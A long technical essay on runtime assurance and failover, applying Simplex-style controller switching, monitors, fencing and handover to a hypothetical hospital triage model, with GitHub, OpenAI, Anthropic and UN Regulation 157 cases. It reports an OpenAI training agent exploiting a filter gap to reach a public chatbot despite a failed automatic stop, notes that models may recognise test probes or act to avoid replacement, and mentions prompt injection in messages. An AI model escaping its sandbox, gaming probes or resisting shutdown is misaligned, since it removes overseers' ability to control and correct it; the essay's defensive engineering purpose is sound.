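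Let *R* be the recoverable set, *x* the current state, and *τ* the time before the next decision can take effect. Reach(x, τ) is the set of all states the system could enter during that time, whatever the primary does within its physical limits. The primary may keep control only if

Reach(x, τ) ⊆ R

so that even its worst command leaves the backup able to recover. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) gives a version for a single proposed action *a* in state *s*: if the predicted next state f(s, a) lies outside *R*, the module must switch. This version interferes less, because it considers only the command the primary has actually proposed, but it needs an accurate prediction.

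Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof each time they change the primary, because the rule doesn't depend on how the primary works, although they still want some confidence in it. They do have to repeat the proof when they change the backup, because *R* changes with it.

### A braking example

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The primary may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, deciding and switching take 0.5 seconds, and the backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared. With speed *v*, acceleration *a*, delay *τ* and braking *b*, the vehicle must switch while it still has at least this distance left:

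d = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / 2b

During the delay the vehicle covers 7.75 metres and speeds up to 16 metres per second. Braking from that speed takes another 25.6 metres, so the rule must switch with at least 33.35 metres left. A rule that left out the delay would switch with only 22.5 metres left, and the vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 10 metres per second.

If the brakes give only 3 metres per second squared, because they are worn or the road is wet, the vehicle needs about 50.4 metres to stop. A rule based on the unchecked braking figure still waits until only 33.35 metres remain. The vehicle again hits the obstacle at about 10 metres per second, even though the monitor measures the distance correctly and the switch works on time.

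The rule should therefore use the weakest braking measured in testing, not the average. On a dry road with good brakes, though, a rule that assumes 3 metres per second squared takes control from the primary 17 metres, or about a second of driving, earlier than necessary. Halving the switching delay to 0.25 seconds would recover some of that distance, reducing the original 33.35 metres to 27.8.

### Looking far enough ahead

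A rule that looks only one step ahead has no margin for what its model of the machine leaves out. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their wheeled delivery robot had to stay within one metre of its path, and its decision module ran every 0.05 seconds. They created a fault by reversing the primary's steering. In all 4,000 runs simulated with the equations they had used to calculate the recoverable sets, predicting one step ahead kept the robot within the limit.

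On the real robot, the same one-step rule let it stray between 5.4 and 11.4 metres. Looking ten steps (half a second) ahead mostly worked, and looking 15 steps ahead kept it within 0.69 metres in every test. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. Leaving them out is like setting *τ* to a fraction of its true value in the braking example.

Jäger and colleagues also gave the decision module two backups. The slower one could recover from more situations, so the module could start with it and then switch to the faster one. In simulation, this let the primary drift slightly further before a backup took over, 0.44 metres on average compared with 0.41 and 0.39 for the single backups. On the real robot, with a ten-step prediction, the pair broke the one-metre limit in three of 43 interventions, while the single backups never broke it in 86. The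 failures happened when the module switched directly to the faster backup during a recovery. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a switch between backups needs its own safety margin.

The final test used a neural network as the primary controller on an urban track, with a 12-step prediction horizon. In three runs the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres, and the backups intervened briefly about once per run. Checking took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, well within the 50 available.

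### When nobody can verify the backup

Classic Simplex requires a backup that engineers have proved safe, which rules out many of the best controllers. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof with a check at every step. The primary proposes one command, and the backup adds further commands to make a complete plan. The decision module then checks whether the plan stays safe throughout and leaves the system able to stay safe forever, for example with a car parked at the roadside. If so, the module stores the plan and carries out its first command. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

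The decision module keeps the system safe even if both controllers are faulty, because it starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe one. The proof assumes that the module is correct and that the model of the machine is accurate, including its limits on outside disturbances. A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues also proved that the primary keeps control throughout if it always proposes recoverable commands, the backup always finds a safe plan where one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

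In simulation, Black-Box Simplex kept both robots and aircraft at least the required distance apart. Twelve robots crossed a circle with a smallest gap of 1.724 units, where 1.7 was required, and the decision module rejected the proposed plans ten times. For F-16 aircraft, the backup was a neural network derived from a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the original system let two of them pass 175 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them 1,602 feet apart. When fifteen aircraft crossed, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet.

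The main difficulty is computing time. On a laptop, the flight simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Checking one minute of flight for 15 aircraft, one after another, would take about 16 seconds, but the system chose new commands every two seconds. If a check finished late, the aircraft would safely follow the stored plan but make less progress towards their destinations.

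The hospital can borrow the idea of a stored plan. Staff can prepare an instruction beforehand to show a nurse every message in order of arrival, which needs no model. But the hospital can't simulate what would happen to a patient whose message the model had marked "not urgent", so it has no equivalent of the check.

### What the monitor may use from the primary

A monitor with too little information will intervene too often. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues, 2026) studies a car whose safety system detects obstacles by laser but cannot see lane markings, so it brakes for a vehicle parked in the next lane. The primary system detects lanes, but safety standards forbid a safety system from relying on unverified outputs like these.

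Bansal and colleagues allowed the safety system to use the primary's lane detection and tested the result in a driving simulator. With an undetected obstacle in the next lane, the older design finished the route in one of ten runs and the new one in seven. With an obstacle in the car's own lane, the primary alone crashed every time, and both protected designs stopped safely. In a separate simulator, the safety system instead passed information about the obstacle to the primary's planner, so that the planner could choose another route before the brakes took over. The car finished 29 of 39 runs.

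Under their proof, the safety system may use a part of the primary only if that part neither supplies input to the supervised function nor depends on it. If the part supplies input, one fault could corrupt both the primary and the check. Suppose the hospital's software shortens long messages before the model reads them. The model could miss "chest pain" in the last line, and a monitor reading the same shortened text would not catch the error.

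The condition still allows a common input, and in the main experiments a single neural network produced both the lane and the obstacle detections, so a fault early in that network could damage both. The guarantee also assumes correct lane detection, working brakes and sensors, and stationary obstacles. If both detectors failed, and each fault had an even chance of spreading along each link in the paper's model, the whole system would fail 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the older design and 75 per cent for a car with no safety system. Giving the monitor more information makes it less cautious but also adds a way for it to fail along with the primary.

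### Giving control back

*Neural Simplex Architecture* adds a rule for returning control to the primary and retrains the primary while the backup is in control. The primary keeps proposing actions, but the system does not carry them out. Instead, it uses a model of the machine to calculate where each action would have led, assigns a reward, and trains the primary on the result. Mistakes by the retrained primary do not break the safety guarantee if the backup can still protect the machine. But the primary learns from a model, and Jäger and colleagues found how much such a model can differ from the real machine.

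The rule for returning control to the primary should be stricter than the rule for switching to the backup. Nesti and colleagues demonstrated this with a pole that a motor had to balance upright. They calculated an instability index, which was 0 when the pole was balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which they estimated it could recover. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and gave control back only when it fell below 0.1. Because the index grows with the square of the distance from balance, 0.1 is about a third of the way to the edge. If both thresholds had been 1, the backup would have given control back while the pole was barely recoverable, and the primary could have immediately pushed it out again, causing the repeated switching that engineers call flapping or chattering.

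Jäger and colleagues varied their return threshold between 80 and 100 per cent of an inner safe region and found no systematic effect on how well the robot followed its path. The inner region lay well inside the recoverable set, so even the loosest setting left a gap between the thresholds for leaving and returning. Their finding is therefore consistent with the pendulum result.

Another way to avoid an abrupt change is to mix the two controllers' commands. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) describes the classic switch as changing the primary's weight from 1 to 0 and the backup's from 0 to 1, and proposes making this change gradually. Jäger and colleagues object that opposing commands can cancel out. If the primary steers left around a tree and the backup steers right, averaging their commands can send the vehicle straight into the tree.

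The safety system on Nesti and colleagues' rover limited the primary in stages instead. As the rover approached an obstacle, the system capped its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and finally stopped it. After a stop, a person had to approve the return to the primary. When the researchers simulated an attacker who doubled the primary's speed commands, the caps let the rover finish its course without a collision or a stop.

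### When the recoverable set can't be calculated

For an outage, the hospital can calculate something close to a recoverable set. In the earlier example, the steps after the alarm took 16 minutes, so the alarm must sound before the oldest message has waited 14 minutes, or earlier if the backup needs time to find the urgent messages.

This kind of calculation doesn't work for wrong answers, because the software can't observe patients' actual condition. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes putting a Simplex-style safety layer around systems that contain language models and setting its thresholds from tests. In the hospital, those thresholds would have to apply to indirect signs of wrong answers.

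The simplest sign of failure is the error rate. Suppose 1 per cent of requests normally fail, and the monitor counts failures in each block of ten requests, which takes six minutes to arrive. The table shows how the threshold affects false alarms and delay.

| Failures in ten that raise an alarm | False alarms | Average time to notice 20 per cent failing | Average time to notice 50 per cent failing |
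|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One a day | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 3 | One in five weeks | 19 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 4 | One in nearly six years | 50 minutes | 7 minutes |

All three thresholds detect a severe outage quickly, but their results differ greatly when only some requests fail. A threshold of three is reasonable if the software resends failed requests, since most messages would still get through. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but a brief network fault can affect several requests in a row, so false alarms would be more common than the table shows.

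A known-answer probe can detect fluent wrong answers that an error count can't. The hospital sends messages whose urgency nurses have already decided to the primary, and counts how many urgent ones it misses. If it sent 100 every hour, a healthy primary would miss about two and the primary after the bad update about ten. An alarm set at eight misses in an hour would sound falsely about once every six weeks, and would have a 79 per cent chance of catching the bad update in any given hour. A nurse rereading a daily sample of "not urgent" messages would find misses far more slowly.

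The probes would cost about $24 a day, as much as sorting the real messages. Staff should draw new probes each time from a large collection, because a model may always answer the same message in the same way, so repeating it would add little evidence. The probes should also look like ordinary messages, and the surrounding software should keep them out of the nurses' queue. They can still miss a fault that affects only new kinds of message, and a misaligned primary might recognise them.

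In a disagreement check, a second model sorts the same live messages as the primary, and the monitor looks for differences. Counting the differences works poorly here. If the models normally disagree on 2 per cent of messages, or 48 a day, the bad update might raise the number to about 55, which is within the normal daily variation. But a nurse could read all 55 in less than half an hour. In the earlier example of overlapping errors, she would find about eight of the 12 urgent messages the primary missed each day, and those patients would get help whether or not the hospital switched. She would also see whether the primary or the second model was usually wrong.

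Human reports are slower and less regular, but they can reveal problems nobody thought to measure. A nurse may notice that three patients with the same symptom reached her queue late. One such report is not enough evidence to switch, but it should immediately trigger a batch of probes that includes messages about that symptom.

A developer can also use the model's internal activity as evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that examine this activity at every token the model produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. The hospital can't monitor a hosted model this way because the provider doesn't give customers access to the model's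 internals.

### How sure the hospital should be

If real faults are rare, a monitor that seldom gives false alarms can still be wrong most of the times it sounds. An alarm set to sound at eight or more misses in 100 probes would give about eight false alarms a year. If the model also got worse about twice a year, only about one alarm in five would be genuine. A second batch of 100 fresh probes takes only minutes, and if it also produced eight or more misses, the chance of a real fault would rise above 99 per cent.

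The level of confidence the hospital needs depends on the backup. Let *m₀* be the primary's normal miss rate, *m₁* its miss rate after the suspected fault, and *b* the backup's miss rate. If *b* lies between the other two, switching reduces the expected number of misses when the probability of the fault, *p*, satisfies

p > (b − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

With rates of 2, 10 and 5 per cent, the threshold is 37.5 per cent. The hospital should wait after the first alarm and switch after the second. If the backup missed 9 per cent instead of 5, the hospital would need to be 87.5 per cent sure before switching.

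The hospital should therefore switch later if its backup is weaker, unlike the vehicle, which had to switch earlier if its brakes were weaker. The vehicle's backup has to complete a rescue in the distance that remains. The hospital's backup takes over ongoing work, and a poor one may do it worse than a primary that is only suspected of a fault. The formula also counts only missed messages as harm. If an attacker might be using the primary to read or alter patient records, the hospital should require much less evidence before switching.

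Separate thresholds for leaving the primary and returning to it matter here too. Suppose 20 per cent of requests to the primary are failing, and the hospital leaves it when three in a block of ten fail. While using the backup, the hospital sends copies of the messages to the primary to test whether it has recovered. If the hospital returned after any block with fewer than three failures, it would leave and return about 52 times a day. It could instead return only after 100 consecutive test requests with no more than three failures. A healthy primary would pass this test 98 per cent of the time, while one that failed 20 per cent of requests would almost never pass. The stricter test would keep the hospital on the backup for about an hour longer after the primary recovers.

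### Who may order a switch

People rarely dispute whether to switch during an outage, but they often do after a loss of trust, because the primary still appears to work and stopping it means someone loses money or time. OpenAI faced such a decision in September 2026.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent was trying to identify a person from biographical clues during a training run. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the internet address filter and reached a public chatbot. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the agent asked the chatbot a test question about France and then sent 18 requests for help with the task. An automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run two and a half hours after receiving an alert.

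In August, OpenAI had described a rule for such cases. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a possible problem surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. Under this rule, staff can stop a model without first proving that it is dangerous. The rule probably covered the September run, and if so, staff took five times as long as it allowed.

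OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its safety case, the written argument that the work was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, like the brake figure in the earlier example. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* calls this the company's second pause in three months, though its headline links the decision to a different set of incidents.

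OpenAI started the pause after one incident but set two conditions for ending it. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and to carry out more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* adds that OpenAI would not resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. Neural Simplex, by contrast, retrains a primary that has made a mistake and lets it return to control. This is possible because a verified backup protects the system whatever the primary has learned, whereas OpenAI had just found that its equivalent protection did not work.

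The pause is only a partial guide for other operators. OpenAI stopped its own research, where stopping is close to a safe state, but a 30-minute review would use up the hospital's whole allowance. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met its conditions, and it has a commercial reason to resume. It expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so the problem of faults shared through training also applies here.

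The hospital could divide the authority like this:

| Decision | Who may take it |
|---|---|
| Leave the primary during an outage | The on-call engineer, or the software if nobody answers within five minutes |
| Leave it after two failed batches of probes | The senior nurse on duty |
| Leave it on suspicion of an attack or misalignment | Any senior nurse, engineer or security officer, without waiting for proof |
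| Return to it | The head of nursing and an engineer together |

The five-minute limit would shorten the 21-minute handover to 16. The primary may report its own problems, but it should have no way to block or delay a switch, or to order its own return to control. This also means the engineer who depends on the primary for other work shouldn't be the only person able to turn it off.

Giving more people the power to switch creates a risk of misuse. An attacker who could trigger false alarms might force the hospital onto its weaker backup, which would miss between three and four more urgent messages a day than a healthy primary. Requiring a second signature before each switch would reduce that risk but delay necessary switches. The hospital could instead let one person order the switch and immediately notify a second, who would review the evidence while the backup ran.

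## Carrying out the switch and the return

After someone orders a switch, the operator has to move the work from one system to another without losing or repeating any of it. In the hospital's 21-minute handover, this takes six minutes, one to cut off the old primary and five for everything else. About ten more messages arrive in that time.

### The order of the steps

The hospital's staff, or software acting for them, would work through seven steps:

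1. Freeze new work, so that messages wait in the hospital's own queue instead of going to the primary.
2. Fence the old primary by withdrawing its credentials and its access to the queue, and stopping any tools it has running.
3. Establish what the primary had finished.
4. Pass on the state the successor needs, such as the queue and the record of finished work.
5. Grant the successor its authority.
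6. Confirm that the successor is acting.
7. Tell the people affected.

If the hospital fenced the primary while it was still receiving messages, the primary could no longer process them, and some might be lost. Staff should list the finished work only after fencing, because a primary that is still working will make the list out of date. The successor needs the list before it receives authority, or it may repeat finished work.

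To confirm that the backup has taken over, staff need to see a result in the live system. They could send a test message about chest pain and check that it reaches a nurse's screen. A log entry showing that the backup started is weaker evidence, because the backup may be running without access to the queue. Staff make the general announcement last so that it is accurate, but they must give much earlier notice to any nurse who has to start reading messages.

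If an attacker may be using the primary, the hospital should fence it first and freeze new work immediately afterwards. A few messages may go missing, but staff can find them later by comparing the record of incoming messages with the queue. Staff may never be able to undo what an attacker does to patient records with an extra minute of access.

### Cutting off the old primary

Changing a password is often not enough to fence a system. The primary may still have a session token from an earlier login, a temporary pass that stays valid for an hour or more. Its software may have collected 20 messages from the queue before losing access to it. If the primary is an agent, it may also have started a script or a second agent with its own credentials. The operator therefore needs to list in advance everything the primary can start or log in to.

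The best place to enforce the fence is the system that receives the primary's commands. Engineers often do this with a counter that goes up at every handover. If the primary holds number 7 and the successor receives number 8, the message database rejects any command marked 7 from then on. This also stops commands that the primary sent before the switch but that arrive after it because the network is slow.

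A network fault can make it impossible to contact the old primary or the system it controls. The usual answer is a lease, which is authority that expires unless the holder renews it. If a lease lasts *T* seconds and the computers' clocks may differ by up to *ε* seconds, the successor can safely start once

T + ε

seconds have passed since the last renewal. With a two-minute lease, the hospital might have to wait two minutes of its 30, but nobody would need to reach the primary at all. The message database should check whether the lease has expired. If the primary did the checking, a faulty or misaligned one could simply carry on.

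### Duplicate and half-finished actions

After fencing, staff will usually find some actions whose outcome they don't know. For example, the primary may have sent a command and lost its connection before the reply came back. Sending the command again is harmless if repeating it changes nothing, as when the backup marks a message urgent that the primary had already marked. But if the hospital's primary could also order repeat prescriptions, a second command might send the patient a double supply.

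Software can prevent most duplicates by giving each action its own number and having the receiving system ignore a number it has already seen. Where that isn't possible, the choice depends on which mistake would be worse. Let *q* be the chance that the action already went through, *M* the harm if nobody does it, and *D* the harm if it happens twice. Repeating it is better when

q < M / (M + D)

Suppose past records show that 90 per cent of unconfirmed commands went through. If missing an appointment reminder is 20 times as bad as receiving two, the successor should resend a reminder when the chance that the first one went through is below about 95 per cent, so in this case it should resend. If a missed prescription and a double one are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent, so the successor should not repeat the order, and someone should ring the pharmacy to ask whether it arrived.

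An action with several parts can also stop halfway. If the primary moves a message by deleting it from one department's list and then adding it to another's, fencing the primary between those steps leaves the message on neither list. Staff can detect the loss by counting messages. If 100 came in during the past hour and staff find 64 sorted and 35 waiting, one is missing.

### What is safe to pass on

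Nearly everything the primary recorded is useful to the backup after a crash, but if staff suspect that the primary was wrong, compromised or misaligned, its records may pass the problem to the backup. The risk from each item depends mainly on whether the primary could have written or changed it.

| State | After a crash | When the primary is suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' original messages | Pass on | Pass on from a copy the primary could not edit |
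| Decisions about urgency | Pass on | Sort again, back to the last date staff trust |
| The primary's notes and summaries | Pass on if the vetting included them | Withhold, and keep for investigators |
| Scheduled jobs and other agents | Restart those still needed | Stop, then recreate from an approved list |
| Credentials | Issue new ones | Issue new ones, and check for accounts the primary created |

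Even original messages can be dangerous, because any hidden instructions in them that took over the primary might take over the successor too. Staff should set aside whatever the primary was reading when the trouble began and have a person read it.

Starting again from a clean state takes time. In the earlier example, the hospital discovered after a week that its primary had missed 84 urgent messages. To look for them, the backup would have to re-sort the roughly 16,000 messages that the primary had marked "not urgent". If the backup's rate limit were 1,000 messages an hour, and new messages took up 100 of those, this would take about 18 hours. If the two models' mistakes overlapped as much as they did in the earlier test, where the backup also missed 30 of the 100 messages the primary missed, it would find only about 59 of the 84.

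The successor also shouldn't wait for a complete history before it starts. It can sort each new message using only its prompt and that message, while a second process works through the old ones.

### GitHub's 43 seconds

GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) shows how much damage a short overlap of authority can do. GitHub stores software projects and related records, such as bug reports and user accounts. Its applications wrote these records to main databases on the US East Coast, and other databases, some on the West Coast, kept copies.

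At 22:52 UTC on 21 October 2018, maintenance on optical equipment cut off GitHub's East Coast data centre for 43 seconds. Several copies of a program called Orchestrator monitored the databases and could select new main databases by majority vote. The copies on the West Coast and in a public cloud could still reach each other, so they formed a majority and made the West Coast databases the main ones. When the connection came back, GitHub's applications immediately began writing to the West Coast.

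The East Coast databases had meanwhile accepted several seconds of changes that never reached the West, including 954 in one busy group of databases. Each coast now had records that the other lacked, so GitHub could not safely return to the East Coast or treat the West Coast copy as complete. The two coasts can't have held authority at the same time for much longer than the disconnection lasted, but recovery took 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the disconnection.

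GitHub's account describes no step that stopped the East Coast from accepting changes before the West Coast took over. The broken link would have blocked a command to stop anyway, so a lease, which expires without a command, would have suited this case. Waiting a minute before switching would probably have prevented the incident too, but it would have added a minute of downtime whenever the East Coast really failed.

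By the time engineers understood the problem, the West Coast had taken in more than half an hour of new data. They decided to keep it, even though applications on the East Coast became very slow, and unusable for many users. The successor was working correctly, but nearly every database call from those applications now had to cross the country. Orchestrator had also worked as configured. GitHub later planned to change the configuration so that Orchestrator could no longer move the main databases between regions.

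At 23:19, 27 minutes after the switch, the engineers paused some background jobs, including webhooks (automatic notices that GitHub sends to other companies' software) and the building of websites that GitHub hosts. The pause should have come before the switch. It helped protect data that GitHub had already received, but the West Coast databases kept accepting new changes, which the East Coast databases would later have to copy. The engineers then restored the East Coast databases from backups and let them catch up with the West Coast.

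Recovery took much longer than GitHub expected. At 06:51 GitHub told users to expect it in about two hours, because it assumed the copies would catch up at a steady rate. But the rate slowed, and as people in Europe and then America started work, new changes arrived faster and some copies fell further behind. The main databases were back on the East Coast at 11:12, but the copies didn't catch up until 16:24, after GitHub added more servers to share the load.

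Over five million webhook events and 80,000 website builds were waiting by then. When GitHub began to release them, the system dropped about 200,000 events that were older than an internal time limit. Engineers paused the work, raised the limit and continued until 23:03. GitHub said no user data was permanently lost, but more than a week after the incident its staff were still deciding which stranded changes software could merge and which they would have to discuss with users. Some users had already redone their changes, so merging the originals automatically could have created duplicates.

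### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

GitHub's trouble arose because the successor took over too soon. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it removed the primary system thoroughly but left customers to handle most of the switch to a replacement. The two products share one underlying model. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was on general sale, while only a small group of organisations had Mythos 5, for defensive security work.

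The export-control order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch. According to AI Central's newsletter *Grounded*, it came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by 9:59 p.m. customers' software was getting a 404 ("not found") error with a message pointing them to Opus 4.8. The newsletter gets the day of the week wrong, so its exact times may be wrong too. If 9:59 is right, the shutdown took at most four hours and 38 minutes.

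New sessions could not use either model after that. Anthropic did not explain, in its statement that evening or its later account, what happened to conversations and agсents' tasks already in progress. An agent halfway through editing a set of files might have stopped with only some of them changed, and its owner would have had to work out which.

Opus 4.8 was the obvious successor, but an error message that names a substitute doesn't move any work to it. The automatic fallback described earlier would not necessarily have helped, because it responds only to refusals. Software that only retried after an error would have kept sending requests to a model that was no longer available.

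Lawyers writing in the National Law Review suggested that customers consider finding every tool that called the two models, even indirectly. A company with no setting that mentioned Fable 5 might still use it through an alias, a label such as "latest model" that the software translates into a specific version. Some customers reached Claude through another company's platform, and the lawyers advised them to check whether that platform might keep sending requests to a suspended model. If it did, the customer would have to block those requests itself, adding a second fence.

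The lawyers also warned against moving work straight to another model, because the customer's policies, promises to clients, limits on where data may go, or industry rules might require a review first. They suggested recording when access stopped and which model replaced it. This record also helps with the return, because it shows which decisions came from which model.

Measured against the seven steps, Anthropic fenced the primary well. It cut access at its own end, so neither the model nor most customers had to act. It also told people promptly, through a public statement the same day and the error message. But customers had no warning, so they couldn't freeze their work first. Each had to work out for itself what Fable had finished, pass on the state and check that the successor was acting. Anthropic had little choice about the order of the steps, since the directive applied at once.

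A hospital with a tested backup could have managed this like any other outage. Every request would have failed, so the error monitor described earlier would have raised an alarm within about six minutes. A hospital without a monitor or a backup might not have noticed until Monday. Between 9:59 on Friday night and 8:00 on Monday morning, 5,800 messages would have arrived, 290 of them urgent.

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, which made its withdrawal easier on customers. Many of them probably still had their previous arrangement available. After a year, they might have built prompts, tools and working habits around Fable 5.

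The return came in stages. The US government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide through Anthropic's own products on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

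The restored service differed from the one customers had lost. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and sent them to Opus 4.8. A customer that had approved Fable 5 in June therefore needed to test it again in July, even though its name had not changed.

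### A handover written into law

Cars that drive themselves on motorways have to hand over control in seconds, and *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) prescribes how. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes within its lane for long periods. Drivers may use it only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version, in force since January 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour. The 2023 text allows up to 130 for cars that can change lanes during an emergency stop. The regulation has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record.

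Under the regulation, the car asks the driver to take over by issuing a "transition demand". It must do this as soon as it detects a fault or an unexpected obstacle to automated driving, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. If the car knows about an event in advance, such as reaching its motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond.

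The car then keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over. It gives a visual warning with a sound or vibration, and switches off any film or game on its own screens. Within four seconds it must make the warning stronger. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the first request before beginning the manoeuvre, but after a severe failure it may begin at once.

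During the manoeuvre the car aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, with its hazard lights on. It should stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or simply its own lane. With speed *v* and braking *b*, the distance from the first request to the stop is at least

d = 10v + v² / 2b

if the car doesn't slow down while it waits. At 60 kilometres an hour this is about 200 metres. At 130 it is about 525 metres, and the whole sequence takes 19 seconds, so the car would have to ask the driver at least half a kilometre before the exit.

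The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver, as its successor, is fit to take over. While the car drives, it must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or head movement, each within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning and, after at most 15 seconds of warning, must demand that the driver take over. If the driver responds by taking hold of the wheel, the car hands over control only if it also detects that the driver is paying attention to the road or the mirrors. The hospital's equivalent would be to confirm that the nurse has opened the queue before counting her as the successor, since answering the phone shows only that she is awake.

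Lane keeping switches off at the end of the manoeuvre, and the driver must restart the engine before turning it on again, which makes the return a deliberate decision. The system must also pass its own checks and detect that the driver is in place.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the new regulation as number 185 and notes late changes to its fallback requirements. The regulation covers buses and lorries as well as cars. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and the monitoring of vehicles in use.

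The terminology is changing too. A draft amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", which describes the result instead of the movement. A vehicle can reach that condition and still stop in an unsafe place. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from an engineering standards body, pointed out that the reporting rules then under discussion did not require a report when this happened. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among the rules open to amendment at the June session, so some of the limits given here may have changed.

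### Why the primary should have no veto

Regulation 157 fences the primary much later than the hospital should. The car keeps control until the driver has taken over or it has come to a stop, because a moving car with nobody in control would crash. The failing system must therefore be able to signal the driver to take over, drive for at least ten more seconds and then stop safely. This is reasonable for faults that engineers have identified and that leave the rest of the system working, but it doesn't protect against a fault the car can't detect.

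For those faults the driver is the safeguard, and the regulation lets the driver take over at any time by steering or braking. But it also lets the car weaken the driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision, and stay in control until an emergency manoeuvre is over. This exception makes sense for cars, because a person who grabs the wheel in panic can cause an accident within a second. If an AI system is being replaced because its judgement is in doubt, the same exception would defeat the purpose, because the system would use that judgement to decide whether to resist the switch.

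The primary may be unable to help with its own replacement because it has crashed, or it may resist because it is misaligned. In experiments, some AI models have acted to avoid being replaced. Every required step should therefore work even if the primary sends nothing or sends only false information. The hospital can ask a primary it still trusts for a list of unfinished work, but it must be able to rebuild that list from the hospital's own message records.

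The operator also needs more than one way to fence the primary. OpenAI's staff had to end the September training run themselves after an automatic stop failed. The hospital could close the model's account in its message database and, if that didn't work, block the provider's address on its network. Neither step requires the model to receive an instruction, and the person who carries them out should be able to find the procedure in the manual without the model's help.

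### The return to the primary

Returning to the primary is a second handover, in which the operator freezes and fences the successor. It should be easier than the first because the operator can choose the time. GitHub's databases were still catching up as the working day began in Europe and America. The hospital would do better to return on a quiet evening than on a Monday morning, when a mistake would affect the most patients.

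Before switching back, the operator needs evidence that the cause of the failure is gone. After an outage, the run of test requests described earlier may be enough. After a bad update, the hospital should repeat the vetting. If staff suspected an attack, they need to know how the attacker got in. If nobody can explain what went wrong, a few days of good results may mean only that the cause hasn't recurred. In that case, the hospital may prefer to keep the successor for good.

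Next, the hospital can send copies of live messages to the primary, and then give it a small share of the real work. Once the primary is doing real work, both systems have authority, so the hospital has to assign each message to exactly one of them. It could send messages whose number ends in 00 to 04 to the primary, which gives it 5 per cent, and send the rest to the backup.

The primary should stay at its current share of messages until it has handled enough urgent ones to reveal a fault. Suppose the rule is to return to the backup if the primary misses four or more of its first 60 urgent messages. A healthy primary that misses 2 per cent would fail this test about 3 per cent of the time, and one that still misses 10 per cent would fail it about 86 per cent of the time. The primary would receive 60 urgent messages in ten days at a 5 per cent share, or in two days at 25 per cent.

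To count the misses, nurses would have to read all 1,200 messages in the test, which is about ten hours' work in either case. A small share exposes fewer patients if the fault is severe. If the primary missed half of its urgent messages, it would probably reach four misses after eight urgent messages, which would take a little over a day at 5 per cent. The hospital could therefore start at 5 per cent for two days and then move to 25 per cent.

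The primary also needs a record of what happened while the backup was in control. Bhayani's *What happens when master failover failed* explains a method from a different GitHub incident. At the moment of the switch, engineers note the current position in the log that records every change to the database. When they return to the old database, they apply every change recorded in the new database's log after that position. This works cleanly if only one database has changed since the switch. In October 2018, each database had changes the other lacked, so GitHub had to compare them. The hospital can use the same method by noting the number of the last message the primary sorted, provided that the fence held.

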